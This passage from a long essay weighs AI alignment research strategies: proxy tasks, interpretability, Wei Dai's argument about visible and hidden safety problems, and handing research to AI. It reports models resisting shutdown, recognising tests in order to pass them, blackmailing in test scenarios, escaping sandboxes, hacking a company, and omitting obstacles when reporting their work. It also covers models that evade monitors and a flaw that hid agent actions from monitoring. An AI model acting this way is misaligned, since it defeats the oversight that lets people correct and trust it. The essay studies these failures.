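Experiments on current models deal most directly with deception and can do much less about confusion. Halving the danger from deception would raise the chance of success to about 17%, compared with about 24% for halving the danger from confusion.

A commenter, apparently Wentworth, answered that people who measure one thing to learn about another usually misunderstand how the two are connected, and would do better to ignore the measurement. The author had compared the problem to checking whether a student understands algebra. A teacher can't see understanding, but she can set harder questions, check for hidden devices and leave the room. These checks work better for ability than for motives, because a student will struggle to fake the answer to a problem he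 has never seen but can easily pretend to enjoy algebra while the teacher is watching.

### How proxy tasks are supposed to help

*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) argued that aligning superhuman AI was an unsolved machine learning problem that people could study scientifically as models improved. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which in 2025 gave up on fully reverse-engineering models, has since developed a procedure for studying it this way.

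The researchers begin with a long-term aim, such as being able to tell whether future models are aligned. They narrow this to a goal that would be a step toward it, such as stopping models from acting differently when someone tests them. Then they look for a proxy task, such as suppressing a current model's recognition that it is being tested. Before starting, they ask whether success on the task would make them believe they were closer to the goal, and if it wouldn't, they need another task.

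Next they try the simplest methods, such as rewording the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, or writing the beginning of its answer and letting it continue. They can also train a simple detector on the network's internal activity, or add and subtract patterns in that activity. They turn to more complicated methods only when the simple ones have failed.

The team used this approach to investigate why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down before it had finished some maths problems, occasionally even after it was asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that two conflicting instructions had confused it. It always complied once they told it that the shutdown took priority, so they didn't examine its internal activity. But the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex programming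 models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification, so confusion may not fully explain the behaviour in other models.

The team allows two weeks for open-ended exploration. Researchers choose a setting that resembles future systems in some important way, follow their curiosity, and stop every few days to ask what they have found. At the end, they look for a task that could show the finding is real. If they can't find one, they may extend the project once, with another time limit, but otherwise they should try something else. The team sets the limit because it thinks many researchers persist too long with ideas that aren't working. It concedes that this approach may sacrifice some of the most important discoveries, and its members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs.

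A team can also become very good at a proxy task without getting closer to its goal. A lie detector might catch every model that writes "I should lie now" but miss all those that deceive people more carefully. So the researchers regularly look for ways to succeed at the task that wouldn't help with the goal, and test their methods on different kinds of data. They change the task if doing well on it no longer indicates progress toward the goal.

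In the comments on the team's announcement, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah disagreed about how far such work can go. Ngo said that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all within ten years. He wants more research that would let people know in advance that a method works. Shah, who thinks nearly all progress comes in modest steps, replied that monitoring an AI's written reasoning or strengthening human oversight could prevent a catastrophe, though perhaps nobody could know this beforehand.

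A short deadline makes this choice harder. If proving that a method works would take 30 years, an unproven method with a 70% chance of working is well worth having. But anyone who thinks a failure would be irreversible has good reason to demand far more than a 70% chance before a company builds the AI.

### Sparse autoencoders and a model that recognised tests

Sparse autoencoders show how fast feedback can mislead. Google DeepMind's researchers were improving these tools' scores for reconstructing a network's activity. They knew that a perfect reconstruction would be a great achievement, but nobody knew how valuable a better but still imperfect one was. Nobody had checked whether higher scores led to the results the researchers ultimately wanted.

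Practical tasks gave clearer results, many of them disappointing. Detectors built with these tools mostly failed to beat ordinary ones on unfamiliar data, although another study found that the tools helped to spot personal information in text, though not when the text was only in English. The tools also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. They did lead to unexpected discoveries, including internal signals of whether a model knows anything about a person or place.

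This history supports the commenter who said that people often misunderstand their measurements. It also supports the team's method, because the practical tasks revealed the mistake. They did so because researchers can check the answers on today's models. However, nobody can yet test whether success on those tasks predicts success on a much more capable AI.

A test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes closer to the failures that critics fear. According to Google DeepMind, the model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. Claude had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass. A model that behaved well everywhere would have scored the same, so the score alone couldn't show whether Claude would also behave well when it didn't think it was being tested.

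Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic then used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted that pattern while the model was running, misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They didn't need anything like a full explanation of the network. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, although the DeepMind researchers would have expected them to make the job easier.

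Defenders of fast feedback can fairly claim this as a success. Researchers had predicted for years that an AI might behave better when it knew someone was testing it, but before 2025 they had seen only minor examples. When the problem became serious, people could still examine and correct the model that had it, so researchers had warning of at least one of the failures that critics worried about.

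But the warning looked like good news, and a team that trusted the 0% might have concluded that it had solved the problem. Claude also sometimes said it thought it was being tested, which a model determined to deceive its developers would avoid saying. For critics, the episode shows why behavioural tests become less informative as models become more capable, even if a few researchers noticed the problem this time.

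It is also unclear how much to trust the 8%. The pattern that Lindsey's team subtracted might have included concepts related to misbehaviour, so removing it could have caused some of the bad behaviour. DeepMind's researchers doubt that this happened but think it is important to check. Several other patterns completely stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone in the test scenarios. The result therefore depends on which pattern the researchers choose, and if they kept searching until misbehaviour rose, they could create the misbehaviour they were looking for. According to DeepMind, Lindsey chooses a pattern by how well it suppresses test recognition, without considering the misbehaviour rate.

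Researchers could check this by training two models, one that misbehaves only when it thinks nobody is testing it and one that never misbehaves. If subtracting the pattern made both misbehave, the intervention itself would be causing misbehaviour. This would test the method where the right answer is known, though a model trained for the experiment may differ from one that learned to recognise tests by itself.

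Lindsey's researchers also departed from the DeepMind team's usual order. They began by wondering what would happen if they made the model think people were really using it, and found that it blackmailed more often. This is some evidence for curiosity-driven work, at least by people with good judgement and early access to a new model.

### The case for understanding the whole network

The pattern that worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 might fail on its successors, and nobody could be sure why. Leo Gao thinks the solution is to keep trying to understand networks completely. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he compares a safety method that works for unknown reasons to software fixed by changing settings until it runs. He expects AGI to be very different from today's models. If researchers know why a method works, they have a better chance of choosing one that will keep working,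 or at least of noticing before it fails. Understanding networks could also answer questions that researchers can't settle from behaviour alone, such as whether a model is scheming.

Gao also thinks fast feedback is essential, and says ambitious interpretability already has it. His main example is research on circuits, which are sets of network parts that together produce a particular behaviour. In 2022, researchers described a circuit that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". It contained more than two dozen attention heads, which are components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500. The researchers didn't try to explain another major type of component in the network.

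Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. A person can often understand one of these circuits fully in a day's work. To test a circuit, the researchers replace the activity of everything outside it with average values and check that the behaviour survives. They compute the averages over all the training text. The 2022 researchers used a slightly weaker test, with averages computed over text from the task itself.

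Gao made the comparison himself, and it favours the newer method. He and his colleagues trained new models to have simple circuits, whereas the earlier researchers explained an existing model. The circuits his team picked out are also generally easier to understand than the rest of the new models. Gao thinks they can probably extend the technique to existing models but accepts that it can't by itself scale to the most capable ones. He hopes researchers would learn how to build an understandable GPT-2 from a fully understood version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first and smallest GPT model.

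Gao and the Google DeepMind team agree on the need for fast feedback but disagree about what to measure. The DeepMind team would judge ambitious work by whether it helps with practical tasks, while Gao would judge it by increasingly strict tests of the explanation itself. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests he and his colleagues can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones to see whether they are improving.

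Researchers also have little incentive to adopt a stricter test, because a more rigorous explanation of the same kind of behaviour doesn't make a paper look more impressive than the last one. They can get results quickly, but a funder may need a specialist to explain why those results matter. Alice had the same difficulty with ELK.

The first commenter on Gao's post objected that its stated goal, full understanding, is impossible. An AI absorbs more detail about the world than any person can hold in mind. Even to answer one question with certainty, a person would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that might change the answer. Approximate explanations are also difficult, partly because some networks compensate when researchers disable a part. But the objection leaves most of the case for the work intact. The commenter liked most of the research that Gao described and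 thought much of it more likely than the alternatives to apply to very different AI.

Another commenter defended the ambitious approach, arguing that simpler methods may stop being useful. If developers use an internal signal of deception to decide which models to keep, they will tend to select models whose deception the signal misses. With a deeper understanding, they might find and remove the cause of the deception. This commenter would call a research programme promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Under the constant-risk formula, the chance of having ten years is 25% with a five-year median and 71% with a 20-year median. Timelines therefore affect the case for full understanding much more than they affect the feedback from any single circuit experiment.

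The practical approach may also make it harder to pursue understanding. One critic argued in 2026 that researchers who study a network's internals have to do extra work, yet compete on the same tasks with people who simply change the prompt or the training data. Projects then survive if they improve the score, whether or not anyone learns how the model works. The critic's example is a tool that uses one language model to describe another's internal activity in words. Its developers admit that they can't trace an explanation to a particular part of that activity, and that the tool might describe structure that isn't there.

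Google DeepMind can reply that some proxy tasks directly test understanding, such as predicting the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a model from acting deceptively. If a method that takes fewer resources protects people just as well, the company should usually use it. The critic is right to worry only if understanding will bring later benefits that today's tasks don't measure. Gao expects such benefits, but the circuits found so far are too small to show whether he is right.

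*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes combining the two approaches by training an AI assistant to explain another model. One part of the assistant compresses the model's internal activity into a short list of concepts. Another part receives only this list and has to predict the model's behaviour or answer a person's questions about it. Researchers can check many of the answers, which gives them fast feedback. In theory, with enough data, the assistant should have to understand the whole model to do its job well. But people would get only the parts of that understanding that the assistant managed to pass on. The assistant could also still guess beyond what the list supports.

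### Where a credible proxy exists

Current experiments can address some of the neglected problems much better than others.

| Problem | Closest task on today's models | Credible proxy? |
|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour only during tests | Suppress test recognition and measure misbehaviour | Yes, if researchers can show that the intervention doesn't cause it |
| Hidden goals | Train in a known goal and have others look for it | Partly |
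| ELK, when the AI is more capable than its overseers | Let a weaker model check a stronger one | Partly |
| Deception in natural settings | Detect lies about a model's own work | Weak |
| Reasoning that is not in words | None that researchers can yet define well | No |
| Alignment that survives a sharp left turn | Give an aligned model new skills and test it again | No |
| Deciding what people really want | Train on people's approval | No |

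The best proxies have a known answer. In one experiment on hidden goals, researchers trained a goal into a model, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to find it. Both groups could then be certain whether the search had succeeded. But the searchers had a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so a good text search could supply much of the evidence they needed. Such a search would be little help in finding a goal that nobody had deliberately trained into the model.

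For ELK, Google DeepMind suggests barring researchers from reading a model's outputs and letting them show the outputs only to a weaker model. This imitates a future in which people can't follow what an AI says. It can expose methods that depend on an overseer who understands everything, but a method that works when the overseer is slightly less capable than the model may fail when the gap is larger.

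Deception is harder to study in natural settings because researchers first have to establish that a false statement was a lie. The DeepMind team thinks it would be reasonable to put off work on lie detection until better examples appear. It also thinks deception by models that reason in numbers instead of words is an extremely important problem, but doesn't know enough about what such models will be like to study it productively.

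Researchers could study the sharp left turn by training a well-behaved model in many new skills and checking whether it still behaves well. They would learn something important if it misbehaved, but if it still behaved well, they would learn much less about the case that worries Soares, because he expects an AI to gain abilities from sources other than training.

Waiting for better models is least likely to help with deciding what people want. Training that rewards approval also rewards persuasion, and a more capable AI will be more persuasive. People who ask it for help working out their values may then find it harder to tell whether it helped them think or simply changed their minds.

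## Can solving visible safety problems make things worse?

Researchers will probably solve the problems that have good proxy tasks before the ones that have none. Wei Dai argued in November 2025 that solving some safety problems can make the others more dangerous, because AI companies may release a system once its obvious faults are gone.

### Dai's argument

The argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* has four steps. Here, visible problems are those legible to company leaders and policymakers, and hidden problems are the rest.

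1. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI, or allow its release, while visible problems remain unsolved.
2. Solving the visible problems therefore brings the release forward.
3. Hidden problems don't delay the release, so an earlier release leaves less time to solve them.
4. If a hidden problem could cause an existential catastrophe, solving visible ones may do little good or even raise the risk.

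Dai worked this out after hearing that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. Dai had often said he wanted more philosophers in the field, and he couldn't explain why the news made him feel bad. He decided that he really wanted more people working on hidden problems.

He concludes that making hidden problems visible is the most valuable work. If leaders wait for solutions to the problems they can see, revealing a problem is almost as good as solving it. Trying to solve a problem while it is still hidden is less promising, because researchers are less likely to succeed on something obscure, and companies are less likely to adopt a solution to a problem they don't recognise.

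Dai at first gave no examples of hidden problems because he expected most readers to dismiss any example as not a real problem. He later listed many in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (Wei Dai, 2025). For example, AI may manipulate people, deliberately or not, and people who gain enormous power through AI, such as over future space colonies, may develop worse values. He also thinks AI could go wrong in so many separate ways that a short pause in development would achieve surprisingly little compared with a long one.

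Visible problems aren't necessarily important. Dai suggests that "wokeness" is probably the problem most likely to delay a release at Elon Musk's company xAI.

### A cost to other people's research

A researcher who picks a visible problem over a hidden one gives up the work she could have done on the hidden one. Dai adds that her success also leaves less time for everyone else who works on hidden problems. Hiring more people could make up for the work she gave up, but hiring them to solve visible problems would reduce the time left for hidden ones even further.

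The two-project example gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose somebody solves a visible problem today, which is worth 1, and this brings the median deadline forward by six months. Other teams are just starting eight-year projects on hidden problems, and each project has an expected value of 5 before accounting for the deadline.

| Median years to deadline before the success | Loss to each slow project | Slow projects needed for a net loss |
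|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.03 | 38 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 52 |

The loss is about nine times as large with a median timeline of three years as with one of 20 years. It shrinks as the median falls further toward one year, because a slow project would then almost certainly finish too late anyway. So a shorter timeline strengthens Dai's argument only while the research on hidden problems still has a reasonable chance of finishing in time.

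The six-month figure is a guess, and the loss is roughly proportional to it when the median is long. There would be no loss if leaders never waited for anyone to solve the visible problem.

### Do leaders wait?

Several of Dai's readers doubted that visible safety problems stop companies and governments from deploying AI systems. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after an incident in which xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to make companies release a system even if someone had shown them a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems.

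Events at OpenAI in 2026 are evidence on both sides. In late September, as Dai's first step predicts, the company cancelled a launch over safety problems. It had designed the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to work more independently and had planned to release it in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises reports that the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks. In The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for how it told users about its work.

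OpenAI had also paused training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

But visible problems haven't always stopped the company. Earlier in the year, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 even though it had found that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. GPT-6.1's similar fault may simply have been worse, but the situation had also changed by September. In July, as METR later reported, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Leaders may tolerate a fault they can see in a report until it causes trouble in public.

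Anthropic's policy change suggests the opposite of OpenAI's cancellation. In February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The change bears on Dai's first step because it concerns what leaders will do when waiting could put them behind competitors, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has since released a model it would otherwise have held back.

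We can't tell from these few cases how often leaders wait. OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, so it gave up much less by holding back an update than it would have by holding back its only advanced model. Cancelled launches also make news, while a company that notices a fault and releases the model anyway may never mention it. The cases are evidence that leaders will sometimes accept a short delay, but weaker evidence that they would accept a long one while a rival moved ahead.

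### What happened after the fixes

The way OpenAI ended its September pause fits the second step of Dai's argument. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents had used, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October.

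Leaders can act only on the problems they know about. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a separate review by METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

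The release of GPT-6 Astra in September followed a similar pattern. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, and therefore needed stronger safeguards. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had also built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 0% for the new model.

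But a 0% may reassure leaders more than it should. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6 Astra was already very good at recognising tests, even when it didn't say so. It still sometimes acted outside its assigned task in simulated cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026). If leaders took the 0% to mean that OpenAI had solved the problem, part of a previously visible problem was now hidden from them.

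The release of GPT-6.1's successor is harder to reconcile with the argument. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, after an effort to establish stronger safeguards, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model and quoted by Zvi, found that it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Poor reporting was one of Jain's two reasons for holding back GPT-6.1, so OpenAI evidently didn't wait for that problem to disappear. OpenAI also released the new model knowing that it showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

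If leaders ignore some visible problems, Dai would apply the argument only to those "actually likely to gate deployment". This makes the first step true by definition, but the argument then covers much less safety work. For example, one critic argued that Carlsmith's work on Anthropic's model spec, which sets out how its models should behave, would make a model safer without making it arrive sooner, because Anthropic would be extremely unlikely to delay a model over a mediocre spec. Judging by GPT-6.2, research on test recognition looks similar, because OpenAI didn't wait for a solution.

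### How much time do fixes cost?

GPT-6.2 Astra came out two to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have launched, depending on the planned date in October. If a fix brings the deadline forward by five weeks instead of six months, each slow project loses about 0.05 at a three-year median, and it would take losses on 22 such projects to outweigh the benefit of the fix.

Even five weeks may be an overestimate, since delaying one release doesn't delay the deadline by the same amount. Origo notes that OpenAI can train GPT-6.1's underlying model further and use it in later models. OpenAI's competitors also didn't stop. One of Dai's readers observed that a catastrophe could begin during testing or training, before any release. Both of OpenAI's training pauses were prompted by failures involving models it had not released. Pausing training matters more for such dangers than postponing a launch, and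 the September pause lasted 11 days.

These delays were short partly because OpenAI could patch the faults quickly. A visible problem that nobody knew how to fix might delay a cautious company's release for years, and solving it would then bring the release forward by years. Dai's argument is therefore stronger for hard visible problems than for routine faults.

### Will hidden problems stay hidden?

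The third step of the argument assumes that leaders won't notice the hidden problems before it is too late. One of Dai's readers thought many researchers who work on current models would disagree, because they expect alignment problems to become obvious to everyone as AI becomes more capable, and they want to have the research ready by then. This reader found much of the same reasoning in a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. If so, the two camps mostly agree on the logic but disagree about which problems leaders already see or will come to see.

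The sandbox escapes support the researchers who expect problems to become visible. People had worried for years that an AI might break out of its test environment, and by the autumn of 2026 OpenAI was stopping training because of such escapes. The problems Dai gives as examples are less likely to become visible in time. Nobody can observe how vast new powers change people's values until somebody has those powers, and people don't notice successful manipulation.

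The critic who raised the model spec also argued that the best time to work on an existential risk is when it is most visible, shortly before AI becomes dangerous. By then researchers can reproduce the problem in a model and test solutions. Dai compares visible and hidden problems on the assumption that they are equally tractable, but the critic thinks problems usually become more tractable as they become visible. That is often true of the problems studied in today's models. But if a problem needs eight years of sequential work, waiting until shortly before AI becomes dangerous leaves too little time to solve it.

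### Fixes that hide faults

In a comment on Dai's post, Wentworth reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. He was concerned that people who work on visible problems often make the hidden ones worse. His main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which he thinks favours faults that the raters overlook. He wasn't very worried that progress on visible problems would create false confidence.

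Training could make an AI more dangerous even if leaders didn't change its release date. Suppose a model makes ten visible and ten hidden errors in every thousand answers. Training eliminates six of the visible errors and hides three more, leaving one visible and 13 hidden. The total has fallen from 20 to 14, but the model is more harmful if a hidden error does more than three times as much damage as a visible one.

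GPT-6.2 Astra's results fit this pattern, since its scores on most alignment tests held steady while it became better at evading monitors. But a more capable model might evade monitors better regardless of its safety training. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to train copies of the same model with and without human feedback, then look for failures that the raters could not have seen.

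Wentworth also distrusted the form of Dai's argument, in which the reason not to do something good is that others will respond badly. Dai answered that the usual objection to making AI more capable has the same form, since a capable AI is dangerous only if someone releases it too early or fails to secure it. Wentworth thought the cases differed because capabilities researchers directly build the dangerous thing.

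### Visible problems as stepping stones

Dai also considers a counterargument from Paul Christiano, who worked on training with human feedback. As Dai presents it, solving some visible problems is a prerequisite for solving hidden ones. People may need the knowledge and skills they gain from aligning current models to align much more capable ones.

In the two-project example, this works if the fix shortens the slow project by a larger proportion than it shortens the time to the deadline. If the fix moves the median from 20 years to 19.5, it cuts the time by 2.5% and only has to save the slow project about ten weeks. If it moves the median from three years to 2.5, it cuts the time by a sixth and has to save the slow project 16 months. The case for stepping stones is therefore harder to make as the deadline approaches, unless the slow project depends on solving the visible problem.

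Dai questions whether the dependence is as strong as Christiano believes, and how promising existing methods are for aligning more capable systems. He also wants Christiano to consider problems that are even less visible. Learning to align current models might help people align later ones without addressing how power changes the people who control them.

### Is it better to reveal problems?

Doubt about whether leaders wait for visible problems to be solved weakens Dai's recommendation as much as his warning. If leaders release AI despite the problems they can see, solving those problems doesn't bring the release forward, and revealing new ones doesn't delay it. Someone who thinks leaders won't wait therefore has no reason to avoid working on visible problems, but also has less reason to follow Dai's advice about hidden ones.

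Researchers who accept this advice can still do fast, measurable work, since a clear demonstration of a hidden problem can take a few months. Even research on a visible problem can encourage caution if it shows that the problem is harder than leaders thought. One of Dai's readers gave the example of studies in which attacks keep defeating AI safeguards.

Dai adds that researchers should be ready to change topics. Once leaders can see a problem, continuing to work on a solution may do more harm than good if other serious problems are still hidden. Changing topics is hard for institutions, because their staff and funding are committed to the old problem. Another reader replied that visibility is a matter of degree, and that trying to solve a half-understood problem is often a good way to make it clearer.

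He applies the same reasoning to MIRI, which he thinks focuses too much on the danger of a misaligned AI taking over. If someone made a breakthrough in alignment, policymakers might see no further reason to delay, even though many other problems remained.

Dai doubts that anyone can make every problem on his list visible to the people who matter. He took what may be a better plan from a discussion with a reader, Will Petillo, about convincing leaders that there are probably important problems that neither they nor their advisers can see. Leaders would then know that clean test results are not sufficient reason to release an AI. But the warning would still apply after ten more years of research, so they would need another way to decide when to stop waiting.

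## Can AI systems finish slow research that people start?

In the two-project example, an unfinished slow project is worth nothing. But shortly before the deadline, AI systems might become able to do research and continue from where people stopped. Such a *handoff* would give unfinished work some value.

Nesov argued in April 2025 that it is reasonable to work on problems that people alone would need decades to solve, because AI systems might finish the work. If people leave behind partly developed research, they can instruct future AI researchers to continue it. Otherwise they will depend more on the AI's own judgement of what matters. People can direct the AI better when they understand the subject better, so clearing up a confusion could help even in the last few months before AI takes over the research. Nesov thinks this applies especially to agent foundations and decision theory, since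 work on interpreting or controlling language models is more likely to be useful soon anyway.

Even someone who is sure that AI will take over research in two years can accept this argument, as long as some time remains between then and the deadline. The earlier argument for hedging, by contrast, relies on the chance that the deadline is far off.

### How much value must survive?

Let *h* be the fraction of its expected value that the slow project keeps, on average, when the deadline arrives before people can finish it. The project is then worth

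*p* × *v* × [*S*(*d*) + *h*(1 − *S*(*d*))].

If the median timeline is two years, the slow project has a 6.25% chance of getting the eight years it needs, so it is worth 0.31 + 4.69*h*. The quick project is worth 0.42. The two projects are worth the same when *h* is about 2.4%, or 2.5% if an unfinished quick project keeps the same fraction of its value.

| Median years to deadline | Quick project | Slow, *h* = 0 | Slow, *h* = 1% | Slow, *h* = 10% |
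|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.52 | 1.65 | 1.68 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.52 |

A researcher who puts *h* at 1% should switch to the quick project when her median timeline falls below about 2.2 years, almost the same threshold as with no handoff. But if she puts *h* above roughly 6%, the slow project is better at every median. Two researchers who agree about timelines and about both projects can therefore choose differently if one expects slightly more from the handoff.

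The threshold is this low because success on the slow project is worth 50. If it were worth 10, *h* would have to be about 39% at a two-year median.

Nobody has measured *h*, so any estimate of it combines four guesses. AI systems must become capable of the research early enough, someone must assign them to it, people must be able to rely on the results, and the human work must lead to something the AI wouldn't have found without it. Suppose these conditions have chances of 50%, 30%, 50% and 30%, each assuming the ones before it are met. Then *h* is 2.25%, just too low to justify the slow project. Raising either of the 30% figures to 40% brings *h* to 3%, which is enough.

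If an AI could solve the problem from scratch in a week, handing it three years of work would add almost nothing. The theorist may also have little to hand over, because with a two-year median there is a 29% chance that the deadline arrives within her first year.

Charbel-Raphaël, a commenter on Nesov's post, guessed that short timelines still make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. In the example, a tenfold cut reduces the slow project's value from 5 to 0.5, slightly more than the quick project's value at a two-year median. That cut corresponds to an *h* of about 4%. His guess would therefore justify choosing quick work only if success on the slow project were worth less than the example assumes.

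He probably thinks it is worth less. He was highly sceptical that agent foundations is the best thing to prepare for future AI researchers, when the same hours could go to monitoring current systems or to policy. He also worried that the theory might be wrong and that passing it on would entrench bad ideas, in which case *h* would be negative. He suggested that people might do better to leave less guidance but make it higher quality, perhaps covering methods and ways to check results.

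### Who assigns the AI researchers?

Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that somebody has to decide which lines of research AI systems will pursue. If the leaders of AI companies, or AI systems they defer to, make that decision, they probably won't choose a theory they don't respect. He concluded that researchers should put much of their effort into building credibility and a widely accepted account of how their work would help. They might also want credentials and good relations with the companies, which may hire human experts to supervise large numbers of AI systems doing research.

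A theorist can stop worrying about finishing in time, but she now has to persuade an executive that her half-finished theory deserves time on the company's computers. This brings back much of the pressure to produce work that others can easily evaluate. Bob would find it easier than Alice to persuade an executive because he has toy results on debate.

Wentworth replied that company leaders would matter little, because no company was far ahead of its rivals and outsiders could use a leading model for their own research as long as at least one company kept selling access. He thought theorists should learn to use AI systems well as researchers instead of lobbying executives.

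Two other commenters doubted that outsiders would keep this access. Lucas Teixeira expected companies to reserve more of their computing power for their own research once AI could automate it, which would leave outsiders too slow to matter. Wentworth questioned whether alignment research would need that much computing power. Thane Ruthenis suggested that companies might stop selling their best models once those models became very useful for cyberattacks, or sell them only to large, vetted customers. If progress accelerated, a model 90 days behind the leader could also be far less capable, though that gap made little difference in 2025.

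Access in 2026 was between these predictions. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on research questions for days at a time, with $3,000 of model use for each question. An independent theorist with a small grant could do the same. But Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, and the company had deliberately limited the ability of another, Fable 5, to do advanced AI research. Whether Wentworth is right may depend on how much better the restricted models become than the ones on sale.

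### Can people rely on the results?

Another of Nesov's readers objected that an AI used to help with alignment would itself be misaligned and untrustworthy, so people would need to solve at least part of the problem before they could safely delegate the rest.

According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wants to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. The model wouldn't need to be smarter than people. He hopes that this first part is much easier.

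In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that even if AI systems doing alignment research have no hidden aims and don't sabotage it, they could still convince people that a dangerous system is safe. Alignment involves many judgements that have no clear standard of success and that people tend to get wrong. For example, researchers must judge how much a test on a weak model reveals about a stronger one.

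Someone also has to combine the evidence. If three methods each have a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three do so is 0.1%. If they all rely on the same false assumption, it could be as high as 10%. AI researchers that are copies of one model are especially likely to share such an assumption. Bowkis and colleagues worry, as Wentworth does, that training on people's approval favours hidden mistakes. They add that the AI may make mistakes no human would, which reviewers wouldn't know to look for.

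These arguments suggest that *h* depends on which part of a project is unfinished. One example is the theorem about when an agent that rewrites its own code will keep its goals. If people have already found a satisfactory definition of "goal", the AI only has to prove the theorem, and people can check the proof. Without that definition, the AI might prove an impressive theorem about the wrong thing. A researcher who expects to hand a slow project over to an AI should therefore settle the definitions and decide what would count as success, even if that leaves her with fewer theorems to show a funder.

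### Leaving the engineering until later

Jurkovic also suggested delaying projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering easy. If AI will soon write the code, people should spend the remaining months on the work it can't yet do. This reverses the usual advice to researchers with short timelines, which is to run experiments now and leave theory for a world with more time.

*Postponing research can sometimes be the optimal decision* argues that starting a project now is inefficient if a coming tool would let people finish it before anyone could use the results. Its example is a five-year study of how to exploit the natural resources of Uranus, whose results nobody could use until people can get there.

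Suppose an alignment team could build a testing platform by hand in 12 months, or in two months with AI programmers that will be available nine months from now. If the team waits, it finishes in month 11 and has the first nine months free for other work. If the median time to the deadline is two years, waiting slightly raises the chance of finishing before the deadline, from 71% to 73%. But if the AI programmers arrive nine months late, the platform is ready in month 20 and the chance falls to 56%. Waiting is also a poor idea when the work would be useful immediately, such as safeguards on a model that people already use.

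Many people who expect AI soon also expect it to write code before it can choose good research questions. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (March 2026), Africa predicted that AI would do nearly all well-specified technical work in alignment within six to 12 months. He expected much less help with turning a vague worry into a precise question, perhaps a twofold improvement and no sudden change within 18 months. An example is defining deceptive alignment precisely enough to be confident that a test measures it. He admitted that he had little quantitative evidence about this kind of work. He thought most of his own team's research was stuck at this stage, and he advised funders to stop paying for people who mainly implement other people's plans.

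*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* rates research areas on seven factors, including how long their smallest tasks take and how much the work depends on insight. Areas made up of short, routine tasks should be automatable sooner.

If Jurkovic is right that projects with a lot of engineering may be especially good at impressing company leaders, following this advice could hurt a theorist's credibility. A theorist who postpones all such projects could reach the handoff with better ideas but nobody willing to carry them out.

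### Measurable alignment failures

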